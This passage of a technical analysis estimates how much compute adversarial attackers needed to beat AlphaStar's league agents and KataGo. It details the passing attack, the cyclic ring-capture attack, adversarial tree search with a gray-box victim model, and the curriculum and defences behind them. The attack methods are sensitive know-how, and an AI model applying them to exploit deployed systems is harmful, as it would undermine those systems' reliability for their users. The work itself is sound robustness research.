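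| Agent and period | Limit includes repeated data | Limit counts only new data |
|---|---|---|
| Main exploiter, longest run between resets | 22 hours, 30 TPU-days, 2.1% | 44 hours, 59 TPU-days, 4.2% |
| League exploiter, longest run before adding a copy | 11 hours, 15 TPU-days, 1.1% | 22 hours, 30 TPU-days, 2.1% |
| League exploiter, average time between resets if every run reaches the limit | 44 hours, 59 TPU-days, 4.2% | 89 hours, 119 TPU-days, 8.4% |

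The last row follows from the 25 percent chance that a league exploiter resets each time it adds a copy, so it adds four copies on average before it starts again.

The number of players in the league slightly favours the right-hand column. Vinyals and colleagues report almost 900. If the limits include repeated data, the league would have produced about 1,000 players in 44 days even if no exploiter succeeded early. If the limits count only new data, the minimum is about 500, and exploiters that finished early would account for the rest. This is weak evidence because the speed of 50,000 steps per second is approximate.

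An upper limit of 2 to 4 percent resembles the ratios in the robot studies, but it is the most compute a main exploiter could use, whether or not it succeeded. Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many runs reached the 70 percent target before the limit. The opponents were also still learning, and most runs took place against main agents that had trained for much less than 44 days. After five days of league training, for example, a full-length run used 19 to 37 percent as much compute as a main agent had used so far.

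The exploiter also started from an imitation network that already ranked above 84 percent of human players, while the robot attackers started untrained. Neither side of the ratio includes the compute for imitation training, which the paper does not report. Adding the same amount to both sides would raise the ratio, because the exploiter's side is much smaller.

The exploiters also had more access than most attackers. During training, the part of the system that estimates an agent's chance of winning received the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. A full run used between 2 and 4 billion steps of new data, compared with 20 million for the robot attackers, and the opponent made roughly as many moves as the exploiter.

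Nine of the league's twelve agents were exploiters, so three quarters of its TPU time went to agents trained to find weaknesses. If the exploiters' training counts toward the victim's training compute, as it does in Tseng and colleagues' totals for retrained Go programs, the victim's total becomes that of the whole league, and a main exploiter's longest run falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent of it.

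### What the exploiters added

To measure the effect of exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues with and without them. These leagues played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and their training stopped at 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of a main agent's full run. The researchers rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, which is the expected result when the best mixture of agents from one league plays the best mixture from another. A league that others can easily exploit scores low.

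| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both additions helped by similar amounts, and population performance rose much more than the gain in Elo might suggest. Part of that rise could come from the exploiters themselves, because the measure covers the entire league, including them. A main agent would face an outside attacker without their help. The Elo ratings describe main agents alone, but the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had practised against league exploiters may have had an advantage. The limit of 10 billion steps also seems to apply to each agent separately. If so, the leagues with exploiters used more compute in total, and the experiment does not show how the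 main agents would have done if the extra compute had gone to them instead.

The full training run gives some further evidence of robustness. The main exploiters performed worse as training went on, while the main agents did better against 17 strategies that the developers had kept out of the league. These included early rushes, which attack before the opponent has built much of an army. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents became harder to exploit. Each exploiter starts from the same imitation network and has the same training limit, so the fall in performance suggests that finding a weakness came to require more training. How much more is unknown, because no exploiter trained past the limit.

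### The finished AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues did not train an attacker against the frozen final AlphaStar agents. They tested the agents on Blizzard's public ladder, where AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and the matchmaking system chose opponents of similar rating. The final version played 30 games for each race. The researchers note that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A person who met AlphaStar once, without knowing what it was, could not look for a weakness and return to exploit it. Only an early prototype played a series of games against the same professional.

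Outside researchers would have trouble running the experiment. DeepMind published AlphaStar's ladder games, pseudocode and details of the network, but its code and data statement does not mention trained weights. An attacker would first have to train a comparable victim. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's training method with less hardware, using a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. This league processed training data at one thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and generated it at one seventy-third. In AlphaStar's league, exploiters took one or two days to reach a main exploiter's limit of 4 billion steps. If the five TStarBot-X agents shared the hardware equally, a main exploiter would have taken about 12 days to reach that limit if it includes repeated data, and about 56 days if it counts only new data.

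AlphaStar's own exploiters may also have been inefficient attackers. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* replaces them with exploiters that each train towards a given goal. According to its abstract, these are much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league as a whole. If this is right, the late main exploiters' poor results do not establish the minimum training needed to beat AlphaStar, since a better method might have succeeded with the same 4 billion steps.

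## Attacking KataGo without search by making it pass too early

KataGo's developer, David Wu, publishes the program, its networks and its training history, so anyone can run the experiment on KataGo that outsiders could not run on AlphaStar. Go players practise against it and use it to analyse their games. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it.

The victim was checkpoint 505, called Latest, a network from KataGo's crowdsourced training run. A few larger networks might have been up to 150 Elo points stronger, but they had played too few rated games for anyone to be sure. The name is now out of date, since KataGo's public run was still adding networks in April 2026.

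### The cost of training Latest

The training record that KataGo's developer keeps lists the hardware for the third major run, which took 157 training days between December 2019 and June 2020. The run used 28 GPUs for the first 14 days, 36 for the next 24 and 46 for the remaining 119. Of the 46, 40 played training games, up to four trained the main networks and two tested new versions. Wang and colleagues count them all as V100s:

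14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 392 + 864 + 5,474 = 6,730 V100 GPU-days

Volunteers then continued the training on their own machines, so there is no such simple sum for the second phase. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the number of data rows, which are positions recorded from training games for the network to learn from. The strongest network of the third run had 1,229,425,124 rows behind it. Latest had 2,898,845,681, including the earlier ones. If an average row cost the same in both phases, the total is

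6,730 × 2,898,845,681 / 1,229,425,124 ≈ 15,869 V100 GPU-days

Wang and colleagues give 15,881. They seem to have used the row count of a smaller network from the end of the same run, since dividing by that count, 1,228,401,921, gives their figure. The difference is too small to matter.

They call the result a lower bound because a row of training data probably took more compute in the crowdsourced phase. That phase used only networks of 40 blocks (groups of layers) or more, while the third run began with 6 blocks and moved to larger networks over time. KataGo also mixes full and smaller searches in its training games, and these grew from 1,000 and 200 visits in most of the third run to 1,500 and 250 in the crowdsourced phase.

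Caching could have the opposite effect. KataGo stores the network's evaluations and reuses them when a position recurs, which typically saves 20 to 50 percent of the compute for a search. If the saving had risen from 20 to 50 percent between the phases, each row would have taken 37.5 percent less compute. The deeper search would have offset most of that reduction, and the larger networks probably the rest, so the bound looks safe.

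The figure leaves out KataGo's first two runs, which according to the same record lasted 7 days on up to 35 V100s and 19 days on up to 28, or at most 777 GPU-days combined. Including them would raise the total by less than 5 percent.

### A professional's strength, but not a champion's

The network on its own is much weaker than KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength partly from three bots that ran a slightly older KataGo network without search on KGS, an online Go server. The bots ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on KGS, and the nearest players there with known European rankings were 39th and 16th in Europe. This comparison is rough because people may play less carefully online than in tournaments, and some cheat by consulting a program.

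The other estimate starts from ELF OpenGo, which beat four leading professionals in all 20 of their games. Wang and colleagues assume that with 80,000 visits it would win at least 90 percent of games against the best human, then use matches between programs to estimate the rating of Latest without search. In one of these, Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network with 1,600 visits. They estimate its Elo rating at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, when the top human had 3,845. The calculation treats Elo ratings as transitive, although the paper itself describes an exception to transitivity, but the two estimates roughly agree.

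So the victim in this attack is very good by human standards but not superhuman. It is still far stronger than the robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked.

### How the attacker trains

The attacker is a network with 6 blocks, compared with 40 for Latest, and its weights start random. Wang and colleagues could not start from the victim's weights because they assume gray-box access. They also expected random weights to encourage the attacker to explore and find weaknesses, whereas a copy of the victim might simply have become a better Go player.

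In each training game, the attacker plays against a frozen KataGo network. Latest and the older networks used here play without search, but the attacker searches with 600 visits before each move. KataGo's ordinary search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit follows a path down the tree, choosing moves for both sides, and adds one new position at the end, which the network evaluates. In self-play, the search can use the same network for both sides because both players are the same. If the attacker did this, its search would predict the moves of an opponent like itself instead of KataGo's.

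Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the opponent's half of the search and called the result Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search. Wherever it is the victim's turn in the tree, the search runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move from the probabilities it gives. Wherever it is the attacker's turn, in a position *x*, the search picks the move *c* with the highest value of

V(*c*) + α · π(*c*) · √(S(*x*) − 1) / (1 + S(*c*))

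Here V(*c*) is the average evaluation of the positions explored so far after *c*, π(*c*) is the probability that the attacker's own network gives to *c*, and α is a constant. S(*x*) and S(*c*) count the positions explored below *x* and *c* where it is the attacker's turn or the game is over, and V averages over the same positions. The second term is larger for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After the last visit, the attacker usually plays one of the moves it has explored most.

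A victim without search picks its moves from its network's output, so the attacker can predict them almost exactly. The main simplification is that the attacker's search skips KataGo's averaging of the output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, which would make simulating the victim take up to eight times as much compute.

After each game, the attacker's network learns to predict which moves its search settled on and who won, using only positions where the attacker was to move. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training data. The network also learns side tasks taken from KataGo's training method, such as predicting which player will own each point of the board, so it can learn something useful even from games it loses.

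### Older versions of the victim as stepping stones

The attacker trained against KataGo checkpoints 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505 in turn, all without search. It moved on to the next checkpoint when it won more than half its games.

Checkpoint 127 was the strongest 20-block network, but when Wang and colleagues tested it without search, it lost every game to two simple scripts that needed no training. One script placed stones at random, and the other played random moves along the outer edge of the board. An untrained attacker, whose moves are close to random, could therefore start winning almost at once and learn from its wins.

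The attacker did not have to train the older networks, because KataGo's developer had already trained and published them. If a program's owner releases only the final version, an attacker must train substitutes or do without. The passing attack might have worked without the older networks, since Latest without search also lost some games to the scripts. The script that plays along the edge won 45 percent of its games as White.

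Gray-box access also saves the attacker compute. Without it, the attacker would have to train an imitation of the victim to predict its replies, as Bui and colleagues did in their robot attack. Their imitation took tens of millions of steps to learn, and Wang and colleagues expect imitation to take more in Go. The whole passing attack took 34 million training steps. The two kinds of step are not quite the same, but learning to imitate KataGo from its moves alone could well take more compute than the attack.

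### Winning with one corner

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. In these games, White receives 6.5 extra points for playing second.

When people finish a game of Go, they normally agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules instead, which need no agreement. Players score a point for each of their own stones on the board and each empty point enclosed by their stones alone. If even one dead enemy stone is left in a large empty area, the area may count for nobody, so a player has to capture such stones before the game ends.

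Wang and colleagues used KataGo's version of these rules, which makes one exception by removing enemy stones from territory that "pass-alive" groups enclose. A group of stones is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with an unlimited number of moves in a row.

FAR AI, the organisation behind the research, explains the attack on its website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker secures a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It then places stones in KataGo's area, most of which KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes before capturing them, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. The corner counts for the attacker, but most of KataGo's area counts for neither player because the attacker's stones are still there and the groups around them are not pass-alive.

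Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in detail. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. But the attacker could win by an average of 86 points just by passing.

Just before the end of the game, the attacker's own network typically mispredicted the final score in these positions by under 2 points, compared with about 223 for the victim's network. So a much smaller network can learn to judge such positions if it sees enough of them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's self-play had produced hardly any, which fits the general explanation for why self-play leaves weaknesses.

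### Twelve days on one GPU

The strongest version of the attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 percent) against Latest without search. Its training took 12.0 A6000 GPU-days, which converts to 20.4 V100 GPU-days.

| Measure | Attacker | Latest | Ratio, at a 99.9% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | at least 15,881 | at most 0.13% |
| Training games | 91,800 | 56.6 million | 0.16% |
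| Training steps | 34 million | 11.8 billion | 0.29% |

With Tseng and colleagues' higher estimate of Latest's training compute, the ratio falls to 0.09 percent. The three measures agree fairly well here because the two players' games took similar amounts of compute, about 19 seconds of V100 time each for the attacker and about 24 for KataGo. The attacker's own network is tiny, but its search also has to run the victim's large one.

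The 20.4 GPU-days cover one successful run and exclude earlier experiments. Some of those experiments were against checkpoint 469, which is why that network is in the curriculum. However, the adversarial policy was already winning more than 90 percent of its games during much of the run, so a less demanding attacker could have stopped training sooner. Only 35 percent of the training games were on the full-size board, because Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's usual mixture of board sizes.

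The scripts needed no training and could also beat Latest without search, but mostly as White and thanks to the 6.5 extra points. Training produced an attacker that won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. This attacker was hopeless at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it easily with both colours, so the attack passes the test for non-transitivity.

The attacker also specialised in its latest opponent. Late in training, its win rate against checkpoint 127, which it had beaten earlier, fell to around 22 percent, even though checkpoint 127 is weaker than Latest. Whoever trains such an attacker may have to spend more compute when the program's owner releases a new version.

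### A little search defeats the attack

Search can protect KataGo from passing too early by looking ahead to the opponent's pass in reply, which would end the game. KataGo scores that final position exactly, so the network's misjudgment no longer matters. This takes only two moves of lookahead, but a very short search may not reach the opponent's pass.

Against Latest with 8 visits, the attacker won only 15.3 percent of games, and giving the attacker more visits did not help. Part of the problem was that its search still assumed a victim that did not search. Wang and colleagues also tried a slower version that runs the victim's own search at every victim move in the tree. This raised the win rate to 87.8 percent without further training, so predicting the victim accurately helps the attacker greatly. But the slower version won only 8 percent of games when the victim used 16 visits, and the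 attacker could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more.

These results are more modest than those first announced. The abstract of the 2022 workshop version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, claimed a win rate above 50 percent against KataGo with nearly superhuman search, by making it end the game too early. According to a forum discussion from the time, KataGo's developer could make the network pass wrongly without search, but found that even a tiny amount of search prevented this. The published figures are closer to his account, although they still show some wins at 8 visits.

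KataGo's users would rarely meet the attack in practice, since almost nobody runs the program with so few visits.

### A rule against passing

Wang and colleagues also wrote a defence by hand. The patched KataGo may pass only if it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. It also may not play inside that territory, because it could fill in its own space and lose the territory. The passing attacker lost all 1,600 games against this version.

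The patch needs no training, but it has some drawbacks. The patched program won 45.6 percent of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 46.1 percent when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two programs roughly equal, though the shortfall is a little too large to be chance. The average game against the attacker grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game, because KataGo had to keep playing long after the result was clear.

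The patch also created a new weakness. Sometimes two groups of stones are in a position called *seki*, where whichever player moves first loses stones. The right choice is to leave the position alone and pass if no other useful move remains. The patched KataGo cannot pass, so it has to make the losing move. In one example, being unable to pass turns a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. Wang and colleagues trained another attacker, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network, and it learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

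FAR AI explains that the patch was meant to keep attackers from settling on the passing trick. Training against the patched program then led to the cyclic attack, which also works when KataGo searches deeply.

### Did KataGo really lose?

Go players objected to the passing attack as soon as it appeared. In the final positions of the published games, a person would call the attacker's scattered stones dead and declare KataGo the winner. Commenters raised several forms of this objection in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, which has the same title as the workshop version. Some thought that KataGo had trained under rules closer to human ones, so the researchers had in effect tested it on a game it had not trained for. Others suspected that KataGo was passing early because of an option that makes it do so as a courtesy to human opponents.

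Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost, and that they had configured it to use those rules. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and the politeness option was off. KataGo's developer told them that this rule set made up "a few %" of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20 percent counting variants that differ only in details, such as whether players may capture their own stones. Still, no other single rule set was more common.

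The objection that seemed strongest was that the attack worked only because KataGo does not have to capture dead stones in pass-alive territory. The critic who raised it withdrew it after checking the definition of pass-alive. The groups around KataGo's territory in the example games are not pass-alive, so the exception does not apply, and KataGo would have lost the same positions in its training games.

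One of the researchers then wrote in the thread that the scoring rule was "a technicality that KataGo was trained to be aware of", because the network learns to imitate its own search, and the search can detect the loss. A commenter replied that KataGo was only programmed to take account of the rule. The commenter argued that if such positions almost never came up in training, the network had little chance to learn about them, and that learning to handle them might take up capacity that was more useful elsewhere.

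Wang and colleagues are right that the pass was a mistake by KataGo's own standards, because KataGo stops passing in these positions when it uses a little search under the same rules. The predicted win of 134.5 points was also wrong under the rules the network had been given. But the commenter has a point that the mistake matters little, since it almost never comes up in ordinary games and search corrects it.

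### What remains of the 0.13 percent

The dispute over scoring affects the win rate but neither compute figure. Under the rules KataGo was playing, an attacker trained with 0.13 percent of the victim's compute wins 99.9 percent of games. Under human scoring, the same attacker would lose the published examples, and the ratio would not measure the compute needed for an exploit.

KataGo spent most of its training on other rules. A crude correction is to divide the attacker's compute by only the compute KataGo spent on this rule set. If this rule set's share of the total is 10 to 20 percent, which includes close variants, the ratio is 0.6 to 1.3 percent. If the share is 3 percent, which excludes them, the ratio is about 4 percent. These figures are too high, because most of what KataGo learns about Go under one set of rules carries over to the others. Even at 4 percent, the attacker would have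 used far less compute than KataGo.

The lack of search is a bigger limitation of the figure than the scoring. Latest's training compute produced a network meant to be used with search, and the attack beats only the network. When KataGo searches with 32 visits, which is very little for it, an attacker trained for the same 20.4 GPU-days wins almost no games under either way of scoring. The scoring dispute doesn't apply to the cyclic attack, which captures KataGo's stones before the game ends.

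## Attacking KataGo with search by capturing ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues produced the cyclic attack by training a new attacker, again from random weights, against a copy of Latest protected from the passing attack by the rule against early passing. This attacker could not win by ending the game early, so it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then capture the whole ring. Training it took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, over a hundred times as much as the passing attack and about 14 percent as much as Latest. But it also beats KataGo with search, even when KataGo examines far more positions per move than it needs to outplay every human.

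The attack does not depend on the patch. When Wang and colleagues removed the patch, Latest lost all 1,000 test games without search and 973 of 1,000 with 4,096 visits.

### How the ring closes

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by occupying its last liberty. A player can often still save a large group that has several liberties, for example by connecting it to other stones or by capturing some of the surrounding stones.

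A Go expert on the research team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The attacker opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent. A strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.

On move 20, the attacker began building a small square of stones in one quarter of the board. A good player would normally consider these stones dead. Elsewhere the attacker mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect this helps the attacker later, because KataGo tends to ignore enemy moves in an area where it is already strong.

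From move 74, the attacker built a trap around its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones surrounding them connected into a ring. Over more than 100 moves, the attacker placed stones around the outside until it had stones on both sides of the ring.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The expert thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found such a move. The attacker's move 189 made it impossible for the ring to escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of catching up.

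In most games it loses this way, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In one game, its estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 while the players fought over a *ko*, a position in which each side can repeatedly recapture a single stone. The attacker's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

The attacker tends to win or lose by a lot because it gives up most of the board while it prepares the trap. FAR AI publishes ten sample games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

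The expert also examined ten games that the attacker lost, and in all of them it had built a ring or was one stone short of one. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. One reason is that the attacker's search models KataGo as playing without search, so it sometimes wrongly predicts that KataGo will leave the ring undefended. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones. Most of the moves it used to break through were ordinary for a player with a big lead, so they don't show that KataGo had detected the danger.

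The trick needs space. The attacker sets up rings, and wins games, only on boards of 12 by 12 points or larger.

Like the passing attacker, this one plays ordinary Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it on the KGS server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In all these games, the attacker predicted KataGo's moves instead of its human opponent's, which may have lost it some games. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacker does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

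### Why the network misjudges a ring

The leading explanation is a hypothesis from KataGo's developer, David Wu, which Wang and colleagues report. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass information along the group over many layers. If the group branches like a tree, the network can simply add up the partial counts from each branch. In a ring, a partial count can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may not detect that it has already included those liberties. It would then count them several times and rate the ring as very safe even when it isn't.

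Self-play would rarely correct this mistake, because large rings are very uncommon in normal games. A method of judging groups that fails only on rings would almost always give the right answer during training.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the ring shape matters by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change doesn't affect the best next move or the safety of any group, and it shifts the score by at most one point, but many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

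The researchers compared the network's internal activity in the two positions. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in two other pairs of positions, though less strongly in the pair where the ring was safe from capture. They did not stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken in both positions. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on some ring positions, also differed from Latest in these channels.

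These tests are good evidence that the network treats rings as a special case, but they do not show that it counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues caution that the misjudgement may begin in an earlier layer and become most visible at layer 26. KataGo's input also includes some liberty counts calculated by an ordinary algorithm, and the paper does not explain how these counts fit with the hypothesis.

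KataGo's convolutional design cannot fully explain its vulnerability to the cyclic attack. FAR AI reports that a later Go program based on a vision transformer, which lets distant points on the board exchange information directly, is also vulnerable.

Go programs had known weaknesses before the ring attack. Many misjudge *ladders*, long diagonal chases whose result can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. KataGo's developer added a hand-written module that detects ladders, and addressed another weakness, a complicated family of openings, by adding many of its variations to the training. Copying the opponent's moves in mirror image is an old trick that occasionally wins a game. The ring weakness differs because it works against the best programs even when they use a great deal of search, decides the game, and does not require an exact sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues did not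 know about it until their attacker found it.

### Twenty-eight opponents

The attacker trained against 28 opponents in sequence, moving to the next when its win rate passed a threshold. All the opponents used the rule against early passing.

| Stages | Opponent | Search | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Checkpoints 39, 49 and 63, with 6 blocks like the attacker | None | 50% |
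| 4–6 | Checkpoints 79, 99 and 127, with 10, 15 and 20 blocks | None | 50% |
| 7–11 | Checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469, then Latest, all with 40 blocks | None | 50% |
| 12–28 | Latest | From 2 visits to 131,072, doubling at most stages | 75% |

Checkpoint 39 had trained on only 0.2 percent as much data as Latest. The passing attacker could start much later, at checkpoint 127, because that network loses to random moves when it is free to pass. With the rule against passing, checkpoint 127 lost only occasionally, and only to a script that mirrors its moves. An untrained attacker would hardly ever have beaten it, which is presumably why this curriculum starts with the weaker checkpoint 39.

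The team's expert sampled games at intervals of about a tenth of the training run to see how the attacker's strategy changed. Early on, before the attacker learned to capture ring-shaped groups, it beat checkpoint 39 by capturing groups in ways that followed no clear pattern.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating Latest without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with many single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often ensured its own loss by connecting two groups with a move that filled one of its last two liberties. The captured group was sometimes a ring, but usually not. This version won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually still save the group until the move before the capture, and a moderate search can look that far ahead.

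The attacker mostly used rings from about 270 million training steps, but it still struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million. Towards the end of its training, it improved by setting traps that left more moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the capture. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seem to need a gap of at least three moves.

The researchers measured this delay in two samples of 25 games that the attacker had won. It averaged 6.4 moves in games between an earlier version of the attacker and a victim with little search, and 8.4 moves in games between the final version and a victim with 10 million visits. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014). The expert also found that the positions in the second sample were more complex and offered more plausible moves, so the victim had more to search through.

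As the attacker improved against strong opponents, it got worse against checkpoint 39. Checkpoint 39 plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group. The expert doesn't think it detected the traps in advance.

### What the compute bought

Wang and colleagues measured the win rate at several points during training, so the attack's training compute can be reported at several win rates as well as in a single ratio. The first three rows of the table are for Latest with the rule against passing, and the last two are for Latest without it.

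| Attacker's training, V100 GPU-days | Compute ratio | Victim's visits per move | Win rate | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 749.6 | 4.7% | 4,096 | 64.6% | about 50 |
| 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 4,096 | 94% | about 50 |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The ratios use the lower bound of 15,881 GPU-days for Latest. With the higher estimate by Tseng and colleagues, they fall to 3.5, 5.6 and 10.3 percent.

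For an attacker that only has to beat KataGo with 4,096 visits, 7.6 percent is the most informative ratio. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days of training raised the win rate at that level of search by less than two percentage points, well within the margin of error of a 50-game sample. They probably helped more against deeper search, because the last stages of the curriculum used up to 131,072 visits. How much more is unclear, since Wang and colleagues did not report how the versions trained with less compute perform against a million visits.

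KataGo with 4,096 visits is far better than any person. Wang and colleagues estimate that even with 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points above the top human player, a gap at which the stronger side wins about 97 percent of games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it beat its professional opponents.

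The two results for very deep search are less certain than the others. Each comes from only 50 games, and the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91 percent for a million visits and from about 58 to 84 percent for 10 million, so the drop between them could be chance. To finish these games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran parts of the search in parallel, 10 at a million visits and 1,024 at 10 million. Parallel search usually makes a program somewhat weaker than the same number of visits made in sequence.

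More search does help KataGo, though. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing move, and let it search longer. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time when given a billion visits.

The attacker used 600 visits per move in all these games. It did best with 128 to 600 visits. When the victim used 10 million visits, it examined about 17,000 times as many positions per move as the attacker, so the attacker was not winning by looking further ahead.

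The 2,223 GPU-days cover all of one successful run, which took about 933 days of processor time on the hardware that Wang and colleagues used. The total excludes their earlier experiments and the other attacker they trained against the patched program, which learned to exploit the patch itself.

### Why 2 percent of the games took 14 percent of the compute

The attacker played about 1.01 million training games, 1.8 percent of the 56.6 million played to train Latest, but used 14 percent as much compute. An average game in the attacker's training therefore used about 190 seconds of V100 time, nearly eight times as much as in KataGo's training and ten times as much as in the passing attack.

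Most of this time went into the victim's search, according to a rough calculation for one move by each side. Wang and colleagues measured 3.34 × 10^10 arithmetic operations per evaluation for a network the size of Latest and 7.00 × 10^8 for one the size of the attacker's. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about 300 of the attacker's 600 visits per move run the victim's network, and the rest run the attacker's own. The victim runs its network up to once per visit.

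| Operations for one move by each side, in trillions | Victim without search | Victim with 4,096 visits | Victim with 131,072 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim choosing its move | 0.03 | 136.8 | 4,377.8 |
| Attacker predicting the victim's replies | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Attacker running its own network | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10.3 | 147.0 | 4,388.0 |
| Victim's own move as a share of the total | 0.3% | 93% | 99.8% |

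The attacker's network accounts for at most 2 percent of the operations in any of these cases. Nearly all the compute goes into predicting the victim when the victim doesn't search, and into the victim's search when it uses 4,096 visits. A pair of moves takes 14 times as much compute at 4,096 visits as it does without search, and over 400 times as much in the last stage of the curriculum.

The real differences are smaller because KataGo reuses stored evaluations. But even if this halved the victim's search in the last stage, a pair of moves would still take over 200 times as much compute as a pair against a victim without search.

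The attacker did not face compute-intensive opponents until late in training. After 498 million of its 545 million training steps, it had only progressed to victims with 256 visits per move. The last 9 percent of the steps covered every later stage, up to 131,072 visits. KataGo's own training games never used more than 1,500 visits per move.

Longer games added to the compute required. Games of the passing attack averaged 95 moves, but six sample games between the cyclic attacker and Latest without search took between 345 and 385 moves.

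The 14 percent is therefore a poor measure of how hard the weakness was to learn. The same training games would have taken far less compute if the victim's search had used none. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for ways to attack programs that search deeply using less compute, such as training a fast network to imitate the searching victim. They did not try this, so the figure remains an upper bound on the compute the attack requires.

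### Victim queries in one game

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many times the attack runs the victim's network in a game. The estimate depends on what counts as a visit. The attacker's search gives no weight to positions where it is the victim's turn, but it must run the victim's network there to sample a reply. The estimate therefore counts these positions as queries and includes them in the 600 visits.

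The game lengths come from FAR AI's sample games. The six games against Latest without search averaged 364 moves, and the ten against Latest with 4,096 visits averaged 404. Each player makes half the moves. All the query figures below are estimates.

| Estimate for one game | Victim without search | Victim with 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Moves by each player | 182 | 202 |
| Queries for the victim's own moves | 182 | 827,000 |
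| Queries for the attacker's predictions | 54,600 | 60,600 |
| Total queries | about 55,000 | about 890,000 |

These totals would rise to about 109,000 and 950,000 if the 600 visits counted only the positions that carry weight, because the attacker would then need about 600 predictions per move instead of 300. Wang and colleagues use 600 in a rough calculation of this kind. If KataGo reused 20 to 50 percent of its evaluations, the total for 4,096 visits would drop to between 470,000 and 720,000. The sample games may also be atypical, since the researchers chose them for display.

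Deep search by the victim raises the total number of queries about sixteenfold but barely changes the number the attacker makes for itself. Someone who attacks a program online does not have to run the program's search. If the attacker has its own copy of the victim's network, it can make its predictions there and needs only about 200 moves per game from the online program. The attacker could also use 128 visits per move instead of 600, which would require about 80 percent fewer predictions. In tests against a victim using 4,096 visits, it won about as often with the lower number.

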